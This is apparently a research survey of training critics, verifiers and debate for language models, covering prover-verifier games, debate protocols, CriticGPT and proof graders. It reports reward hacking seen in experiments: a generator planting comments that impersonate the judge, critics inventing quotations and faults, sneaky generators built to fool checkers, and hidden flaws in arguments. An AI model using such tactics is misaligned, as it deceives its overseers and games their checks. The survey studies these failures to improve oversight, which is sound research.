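Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, studied yes-or-no questions. A powerful generator always argues for "yes", and a weaker critic has to give the right answer. The check is meant to be complete, meaning some generator can always convince the critic when the answer is "yes", and sound, meaning no generator can when the answer is "no". In one experiment, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The generator learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the critic learned to look there. If there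 was no plus, the generator sent the coordinates of the most similar patch, and the critic rejected it.

Whether such a check emerges depends on who has to commit to a strategy first. If the generator commits first, the critic can adapt to what its messages reveal. Any message that helps the critic recognize a "no" hurts the generator, so its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer, which Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone". If the critic commits first, the generator will exploit any flaw in its method, so the critic has to choose a check that works against every possible message. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols, if the critic commits before it sees the question. If it saw the question first, it could skip the checking and always give the one correct answer.

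If the generator and critic commit to their strategies at the same time, good protocols are still equilibria, but so is a useless one in which the critic ignores every message and the generator has no reason to send a helpful one.

In the min-max objective of *RLAC*, the generator commits first and the critic responds. That order is safe here because the validator, not the critic, decides whether a fault is real. A perfect critic would find a fault in any faulty answer, and the validator would confirm it, so an uninformative answer wouldn't help the generator unless it also contained nothing to check.

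In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the game to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. In each round, they first trained a small critic to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and earlier rounds. They then trained a larger generator in two roles, rewarding it for solutions that the critic scored highly and that were correct in the "helpful" role or incorrect in the "sneaky" role. Both models restarted from their original weights every round, so only the collected solutions carried over.

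The critics became harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training new sneaky generators against them, using three different rewards. After the first round of training, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a critic with a hundredth of the generator's training computation. A critic with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of them until the fourth round. Training became unstable when the critic had only a ten-thousandth of the generator's computation. A critic as large as the generator stopped becoming more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky generator could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings might also explain both failures.

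They also wanted solutions that people could check, and gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. When they trained the generator only to reach correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. When they trained it against the critic, its helpful solutions became easier to judge over the rounds and ended up as easy to judge as the starting model's. The sneaky solutions became harder to judge in a pilot study, which the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

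Training the generator to write readable solutions made it less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* describes this loss as a drop to 60% correct answers, from 80% for the generator trained only for correctness. Its own method first trains a solver for correctness and then trains a separate translator to rewrite the solutions so that a critic can check them. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy was 56.9%, against 57.0% for the solver alone. The researchers' version of the original game reached only 22.3%. That loss is much larger than the one Kirchner and colleagues found, but part of it may have occurred because the generator had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The study didn't include human readers, so it doesn't show whether people find the translations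 easier to check.

Known answers don't ensure that the critic checks the mathematics. In one variant, Kirchner and colleagues gave a fixed penalty to helpful solutions that were incorrect and sneaky solutions that were correct, and rewarded the rest for convincing the critic. The critics didn't become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, so the critic could tell them apart without following the reasoning. The variant that worked best penalized any solution, helpful or sneaky, that convinced the critic less than average. This pushed the sneaky solutions to resemble the helpful ones, which left the critic with fewer clues other than the errors.

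### Self-play on single steps

In *SPC* (self-play critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a generator and a critic compete over single steps of reasoning rather than whole solutions. The "sneaky generator" takes a correct step from another model's solution and turns it into a wrong one. The critic reads the problem and the solution up to that step and judges whether the step is correct. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1.

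Nobody has labelled the altered steps, so the method labels them with a test. The model that wrote the solution finishes it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeed and none from the altered step do. This test can't establish that the step contains an error. It discards wrong steps from which the model recovers, and it could label a valid step wrong if this model happens to fail after it. Chen and colleagues did use human labels at the start, to select about 21,800 critiques for the critic's initial training.

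Unlike the critic in *RLAC*, this one also sees correct steps and loses reward for marking them wrong. Over two rounds, its accuracy on ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning steps, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. Results on two other benchmarks show more about its errors. PRM800K contains short solutions with human labels, and DeltaBench contains much longer chains of reasoning.

| Critic | False positives, PRM800K | Missed faults, PRM800K | False positives, DeltaBench | Missed faults, DeltaBench |
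|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 32.2% | 25.8% | 54.1% | 36.0% |
| After round 1 | 40.6% | 13.9% | 31.6% | 50.7% |
| After round 2 | 25.2% | 23.1% | 31.8% | 47.2% |

The critic's average accuracy rose on PRM800K and DeltaBench in both rounds of training. But after the first round, it marked more correct steps as wrong on PRM800K, while on DeltaBench it marked fewer correct steps as wrong and missed more real faults. Average accuracy alone, or a test on only one benchmark, would not have shown this difference.

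The second round of training helped only when the critic had a suitable opponent. Chen and colleagues first paired the updated sneaky generator with the updated critic, which it fooled just 13.2% of the time. Training on those games lowered the critic's ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%, possibly through overfitting. They then paired the same generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. After training on those games and the earlier ones, the original critic reached 77.7%. A critic can therefore get worse because it wins too easily, even when its labels are no less reliable.

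The trained critic also helped other models solve problems. Whenever it rejected a step, the model rewrote that step, up to five times. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 78.0% to 83.0%. A majority vote over five attempts without the critic gave 82.0%, and combining the two methods gave 85.2%. For a model that reasons at length, the critic made no clear difference on the harder AIME 2024 competition problems (52.6% with it and 53.8% without), whereas a majority vote reached 70.0%.

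### Faults that a check can't reach

A validator can only confirm faults that fit the form of its check. In the biography experiments, a charge must quote a false claim from a particular sentence, so the critic can't object that a biography omits the most important event in someone's life or creates a misleading impression from true statements. The validator must also label each claim true or false, so a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't record may count against the generator. That would teach the generator to repeat what Wikipedia covers and leave out other true claims.

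To show that a program is wrong, the critic must find an input on which its output differs from a trusted solution's. This test misses flaws that don't change the output, such as some security holes and code that is hard to maintain. If a task allows several correct outputs, the test can also reject a correct program because its output differs from the trusted solution's.

Checking a solution against a known final answer doesn't check its reasoning. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, a solution counts as correct when its final answer is right, even if two errors in the reasoning cancelled out. They also point out that the method needs problems with known answers and conclusions that someone can justify in words. People recognize faces easily, for example, but can't explain how.

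*RLAC* says its method should extend to stories and scientific writing, but doesn't test it on either. A validator could still check some charges there, such as a wrong date or a character who reappears after dying. But no test or reference text can settle whether an ending is disappointing or an argument overstates its evidence, so a judge would have to decide.

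## Critics rewarded for persuading a judge

A judge may know less than the models it is judging. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game for this situation in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both learn by self-play, in which a model plays against itself. After training, an agent can answer questions without a debate.

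Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can check that last claim without comparing beaches or weather. The debate follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments, and each agent tries to steer it to the other's weakest point.

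Counting prime numbers shows how much work a debate can save the judge. Alice says how many primes there are below a billion and gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this for about thirty rounds, until a single number is left. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. With perfect players, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and don't expect trained models to do as well.

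The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For a critic, this means a false charge must be harder to defend than to expose. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds. In their experiment, two agents argued over which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing pixels to a classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, whereas a critic that writes prose can make things up.

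### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described an obstacle that arose when people played the game. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a fatal error but gives no clue to where it is. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to be composite but has never been factored. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. One of those claims is false, but an honest debater who could always say which one would be able to factor the number. The honest debater can therefore say only that one of the claims must be wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the steps of the honest proof. A judge might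 still notice that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. But they could build less obvious arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying. They concluded that a debate can be trusted only if the argument is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues respond in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If she has hidden the flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't reliably tell which of his probabilities are wrong, so on average she gains nothing by lying. The researchers prove that Bob needs an amount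 of computation comparable to Alice's.

Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold is not stable. If Bob gives each step a 99% probability and treats the steps as independent, the conclusion has a probability of about 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the method will reject some correct arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones of the same form. They also had to correct their main theorem because an earlier version defined stability incorrectly. Guan and Hou have since trained language models in this game, and they report misaligned incentives in *When Debate Fails* even though they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

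### Mathematics with a weaker judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to debate reading comprehension questions. Each debater defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The judge saw only the passages that the debaters quoted, and it was more accurate when the debaters had been trained.

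Kenton and colleagues use a setup closer to ordinary training, in which Alice works out her own answer and the judge sees the whole problem. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays Alice and Bob, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the judge. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. The judge can solve about 67% of the held-out problems without help. Alice's accuracy starts slightly below that but soon exceeds it.

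The researchers compared this arrangement, in which Alice and Bob split the judge's votes, with two others. In one, the judge scored Alice with no critic present. In the other, she was rewarded for matching the true answer.

| Source of Alice's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

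The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on correct answers. More important in practice, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas without one it declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. On a task without known answers, nobody could see that decline and know when to stop training.

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

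MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct has an MCC of 0. Accuracy can be misleading. If three quarters of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts 90% of them at random is right 70% of the time but has an MCC of 0. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

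Alice's solutions suggest why. When she had no opponent, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob was there to object, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she didn't develop the other habits.

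The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that the critic gives the higher peak, but they admit this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The four runs with a critic also used different word limits or prompts, and the 45% estimate depends on a single run with true answers.

Training with a critic was also slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. Some of the judge's stability might reflect this slower learning, but a further test makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers paired Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier or later in training, both players seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through, and accuracy held up after that.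 The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycles that the inspection game predicts.

### What the critic learned to write

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. One would expect this if Bob wins against right and wrong answers alike, since Alice then gets no more reward for a right answer than for a wrong one.

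The solution was to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deduct reward in proportion to any excess. Bob could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers think that a critic will hack the judge unless something restrains it.

The 150-word limit may make a critic lose even when it is right, because some errors take longer to explain, especially to a reader who couldn't have found them. Kenton and colleagues consider it essential for future work to find a less restrictive way to balance the game.

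Even with the limit, Bob learned two main strategies. One, which the judge found convincing, was to point out steps Alice had really skipped or claims she hadn't justified. The other was to nitpick the wording of the problem, for instance by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Nitpicking sometimes won him a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. He also used bold type and capitals and told the judge that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

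The standard prompt told Bob that his primary duty was to the truth and asked him to confirm correct solutions. An alternative prompt told him to make the strongest possible case against Alice and never suggest that she was right. After training, Bob behaved the same way under both prompts. Because he is not penalized for false criticisms, he gets more reward for even a nitpick that wins one vote in eight than for an honest concession that wins none.

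Persuasive tricks may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap was much smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

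Kenton and colleagues don't consider Bob's dishonesty a failure in itself. They compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney, whose job is to argue as forcefully as possible regardless of the truth. Only Alice's first answer is kept after training, so Bob's lies never reach a user. But this reasoning holds only if nobody reads the critiques afterwards. In a three-role system, a synthesizer would use what this critic had learned to write to revise the answer.

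### A weaker judge and the right of reply

Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than fifty words to see what would happen when it depended more on the debate. Bob then mostly bluffed. He routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and these bluffs easily swayed the judge. His valid criticisms were almost always about something she had copied incorrectly.

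With the weakened judge, both Alice's accuracy and the judge's agreement with the truth held up best when Alice could reply to the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. When she could reply, her accuracy was close to what it had been under the normal judge. The judge also seemed to focus more on the mathematics, although Alice's replies were full of bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob.

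This fits the assumption behind debate. A false quotation is easy to expose, but only if someone gets the chance. In the two-turn game, Bob speaks after seeing Alice's solution and Alice never sees his accusation, so only the judge can catch a false quotation. The normal judge may have managed this alone, since early experiments with it found no benefit from adding a reply.

Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, but training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as usual. When they also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he made up arithmetic errors and other flaws, and training didn't correct this. The judge's verdicts became less accurate, but Alice's accuracy still rose about as much as it did against an ordinary Bob.

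### Paying the critic to convince the judge of the truth

An alternative is to reward Bob only when the judge reaches the right verdict. This requires known answers, so it can't be used where debate is most needed, but it can show whether the reward or a lack of ability is limiting Bob. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob in two ways. In one, he acted as the judge and was rewarded for correctly classifying her answer. In the other, he had to persuade the usual judge of the correct verdict, which meant supporting Alice when she was right.

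Bob learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly at convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that critiques were too rarely able to change its initial assessment. They didn't examine Bob's critiques closely, so the cause remains unclear. The result does suggest that a truthful critic can be of little use if its critiques don't affect the judge's verdict.

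Other changes failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking, and making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. Preliminary runs that allowed draws or used a frozen critic did no better than runs without a critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude from this that Bob must train alongside Alice, but they give no figures for the preliminary runs.

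### Better answers and worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. Both groups used a judge and trained one model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, but the experiments differed in many other ways.

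| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | hard competition problems | the harder levels of MATH, an older benchmark |
| Starting model | below 67% correct | close to its ceiling on these problems if allowed to reason freely |
| Limit on private reasoning | no comparable limit reported | 768 tokens (word fragments) |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the starting model |
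| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or somewhat under 600 words |
| Last speaker | critic, or Alice if she has a reply | critic |

With the Llama judge, the generator trained against a critic did better than one trained on the judge's opinion alone and worse than one trained on true answers. This is the same order Kenton and colleagues found. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution emphatically. Sometimes it called a solution correct in its first turn and then attacked it in its last, when the generator could no longer respond. With the stronger judge, the same thing happened more slowly. These results come from one run of each version.

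It may seem odd that answers improve while verdicts get worse, but a generator learns from the difference in reward between its right and wrong answers:

learning signal = P(judge accepts a correct answer) − P(judge accepts a wrong answer)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.50. A harsh critic then lowers those rates to 50% and 5%, a difference of 0.45. If 80% of answers are correct, the share of correct verdicts falls from 84% to 59%, but the generator's signal, which comes from the difference between the two rates, hardly changes. If the critic becomes so dominant that the judge accepts 2% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, the signal almost disappears. These figures are illustrative, but they show how the spurious critiques of Wells and colleagues could leave the generator improving while the unlimited critiques of Kenton and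 colleagues made its accuracy collapse.

Kenton and colleagues emphasize that the problems in the two experiments differed in difficulty. Wells and colleagues started with a model that could already solve and judge most of their problems, which Kenton's group thinks is why they restricted its reasoning. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real faults to find, and less reasoning makes those harder to find, so exaggerating is an easier way to win votes. The longer critiques and the critic's having the last word would also encourage exaggeration. The two experiments differ in all of these conditions at once, so we can't tell from them how much each one matters.

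### When a critic helps a judge

Experiments without training help separate what a critic contributes from what it learns to exploit. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), stronger models wrote answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and weaker models judged them. In one condition, the generator alone argued for its answer, while in the other, a critic joined in and could agree or disagree.

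They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge recognizes correct answers and how well it recognizes wrong ones.

| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
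| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The two small changes are indistinguishable from zero. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. The gain on code with the Qwen models was only 7.3 points under a simpler prompt, so the prompt's wording also matters.

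Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern with two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarize them. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at classifying answers, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had seen the critic's claims. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

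In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026, revised in June to add mathematics problems), the same researchers say that a critic helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability. Capability here can't simply mean being able to solve the task, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only one logic puzzle in eight but gained a great deal from its critic. A judge may be able to check a specific objection to an answer even if it could never have produced that answer itself.

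During training, the first condition looks easy to meet in Kenton and colleagues' setup, where Bob could learn to classify answers well. The second condition is harder to maintain. Unlike any of the critics that Elasky and colleagues used, those in the training experiments had learned from reward what their judge would accept without checking, and the weakened judge was probably less able to check anything.

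### Does the critic need training?

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment tested this without updating any weights. For each problem, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 replies to each critique. A judge scored each combination. The researchers could then imitate a better-trained generator by favouring solutions that scored well, and a better-trained critic by favouring critiques that lowered the score.

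The method is called best-of-N. It imitates drawing n samples and keeping the best. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the probability of choosing the one at rank k is

(k / N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / N)ⁿ

With N = 50, the top solution is chosen 2% of the time when n = 1, 18% when n = 10 and 33% when n = 20. To include the critic, the researchers ranked each solution by its average score against critiques selected to lower it.

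Selecting solutions to programming problems by the judge's score alone made them more persuasive but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further gain on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Adding a reply to the critique raised accuracy on the first two tasks but lowered it on formal proofs, where letting the generator think longer worked better.

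Arcadia Alignment doesn't conclude that training the critic is useless. Its main analysis covered only 28 problems, and the estimates become noisier as selection gets stricter. The debaters, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no private reasoning, so a critic would often raise and withdraw several supposed flaws before reaching a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust it. Best-of-N also chooses only among texts that the original model could already write, so it can't create a habit that works on every problem, such as Alice's impersonation of the judge.

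That last limit may explain why Kenton and colleagues found frozen critics useless while an untrained critic did so well here. Choosing the best of 20 solutions gives the generator little opportunity to learn what one particular critic overlooks. Thousands of weight updates give it far more, and in the biography experiments of *RLAC*, the frozen critic's criticisms soon became mostly wrong. If so, a frozen critic should help early in a long training run and then stop helping, while a trained critic should keep helping only if something prevents it from exploiting the judge.

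A single set of experiments could test both this and the disagreement over spurious critiques. It would use the same problems, starting model and judge, and separately vary whether the critic is trained or frozen, how long its critiques may be, and whether the generator gets the last word. The researchers would need to report separately how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, since whether the generator still has something to learn from can't be determined from a falling MCC alone. They would also need to check the critic's charges against the solutions, because neither the generator's accuracy nor the judge's verdicts measure how many of those charges are true.

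## Correct verdicts supported by invented faults

A critic can be right that an answer is wrong and still be wrong about the reason. Take this short proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even:

1. Let a and b be odd numbers.
2. Then a = 2k + 1 and b = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
3. So a + b = 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1), which is even.

The statement is true, but the proof is flawed. Line 2 uses the same k for both numbers, so the proof covers only the case where a and b are equal. One critic points this out and rejects the proof. Another rejects it on the grounds that the sum in line 3 should be 4k + 1, which is odd, but line 3 is correct. A reward that depends only on the verdict gives both critics full marks.

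Anyone repairing the proof needs to know why it fails. The first critique leads them to use a second letter in line 2, which fixes the proof, while the second leads them to change a line that was correct.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing and checking advanced proofs, gives an idea of how common this is. It scores critics on their verdicts alone, and again on whether their reasons and error locations also agree with experts' notes. Under the stricter scoring, the share of flawed proofs that critics were credited with rejecting fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Not all of that drop comes from invented faults, since some reasons were merely incomplete, and a model did the stricter scoring. The best critic, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, met the stricter standard on only 55.8% of flawed proofs.

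### Bugs inserted on purpose

OpenAI made an early large measurement of invented faults in code review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. Critiques of ordinary programs are difficult to rate, because a rater may not be able to check an obscure claim or notice what the critique has missed. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs subtle, the researchers asked for ones that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.

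The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique's overall quality, whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and whether it contained any fake problems or nitpicks (small complaints that aren't useful). A second model learned to predict the overall rankings, and CriticGPT was trained to write critiques that this model would score highly.

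The reward here comes from judges, but they knew about one real bug in advance. A false claim lowers the reward only if a judge notices it and minds it enough to give a lower rating. A critique that finds a serious bug and also makes a false claim may well be more useful than one with two accurate quibbles, so McAleese and colleagues asked about each quality separately.

OpenAI tested CriticGPT on other inserted bugs and on natural ones that an earlier rater had caught in ChatGPT's code. The raters didn't know who had written each critique. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7%. On inserted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The people who wrote the human critiques had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but they wrote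 fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

Models invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did. CriticGPT did this substantially less than ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues still call its rate "quite high". They show the rates in a bar chart without exact figures. The nitpick rate is also somewhat unreliable, because raters agreed much less about nitpicks than about whether a critique had caught a known bug.

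In one example, a useful critique from CriticGPT included both a real fault and an invented one. A program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called /safedir, and it checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It then criticized the program for not letting people write to the files, although the task hadn't asked for that.

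Every program in these two tests contained a known bug, so the results don't show how often CriticGPT invents faults in correct code. CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the bugs inserted for its training.

The researchers also trained classifiers to detect whether a program had been altered. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. So a good verdict score doesn't guarantee that the faults a model cites are real. A model that fails at verdicts may still find the fault if it is trained to write critiques.

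### Completeness against false charges

Two measures describe this trade-off:

precision = real faults reported / all charges made

recall = real faults reported / all real faults present

A critic that reports twenty faults will probably have high recall and low precision, while one that reports only obvious faults will have the reverse. In the CriticGPT experiments, longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones.

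McAleese and colleagues adjusted the balance with a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It makes the critic quote further passages of the program and comment on them, drawing 28 samples per program. It then keeps the critique with the highest value of

predicted rating + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments has a predicted rating of 1.0 and one with five comments has a predicted rating of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, their totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search keeps the short critique. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so it keeps the long one. Changing the modifier shifts the balance between short and long critiques without retraining the critic. The usual setting produced four comments on average.

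Nobody knows which setting would be best for training a generator. Finding out would require collecting ratings and training a separate model at every setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

Human reviewers can also remove invented faults. In the team experiments, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added any. Their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented faults and nitpicks than CriticGPT's. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time, no better than CriticGPT did alone, so the main benefit of adding a person was fewer invented faults. But the teams still invented more faults than people working alone. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), trainers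 also sometimes label code wrongly after seeing an invented fault.

CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second person rated supposedly flawless answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates how much CriticGPT helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some reviewers may have believed it about a problem that wasn't there.

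An experiment with known answers was less encouraging. Contractors saw two solutions to a competition programming problem and had 20 minutes to decide which one passed the tests, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, and the critic couldn't find the bugs either.

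### What a deployed reviewer should report

By December 2025, OpenAI had a code reviewer in everyday use, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe. They deliberately accepted lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want comments for which this value is high:

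P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This is the formula for the reporting threshold, applied to the developer's gains and losses. Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage. If a real bug would waste an hour, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 6 minutes, the chance must be above 94%. Trębacz and colleagues note that a correct comment about style can still be a net loss, such as one about a typo in someone's personal notebook.

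The reviewer can also read the whole repository and run code. Giving GPT-5 these abilities made it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms, and further training for code review improved the results again. When the reviewer suspects a bug, it can run a program to check whether the bug occurs before anyone else sees the claim.

Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for a critic that scores a generator during training, where missing errors is worse than raising false alarms. This critic can also use extra information about the task. But they warn that a generator trained too hard against it may become overly cautious or adopt a stylised way of writing, and they keep the two critics separate.

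Developers changed their code in response to 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's Codex model. These rates don't measure the reviewer's precision, since developers ignore some accurate comments about problems that don't matter to them and may act on some inaccurate ones because agreeing is quicker than arguing.

### Grading the reasons in DeepSeekMath-V2

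Running a program can settle many disputes about code, but most written proofs have no such test. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a critic for competition proofs, then trained another model to check the critic's reasons.

They collected 17,503 problems, generated proofs, and had mathematical experts score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The critic had to list any faults and predict the score. If s is the expert's score and s′ the critic's prediction, the reward was

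R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

with nothing for critiques in the wrong format. Shao and colleagues themselves point out that this reward lets a critic support the right score with faults that don't exist.

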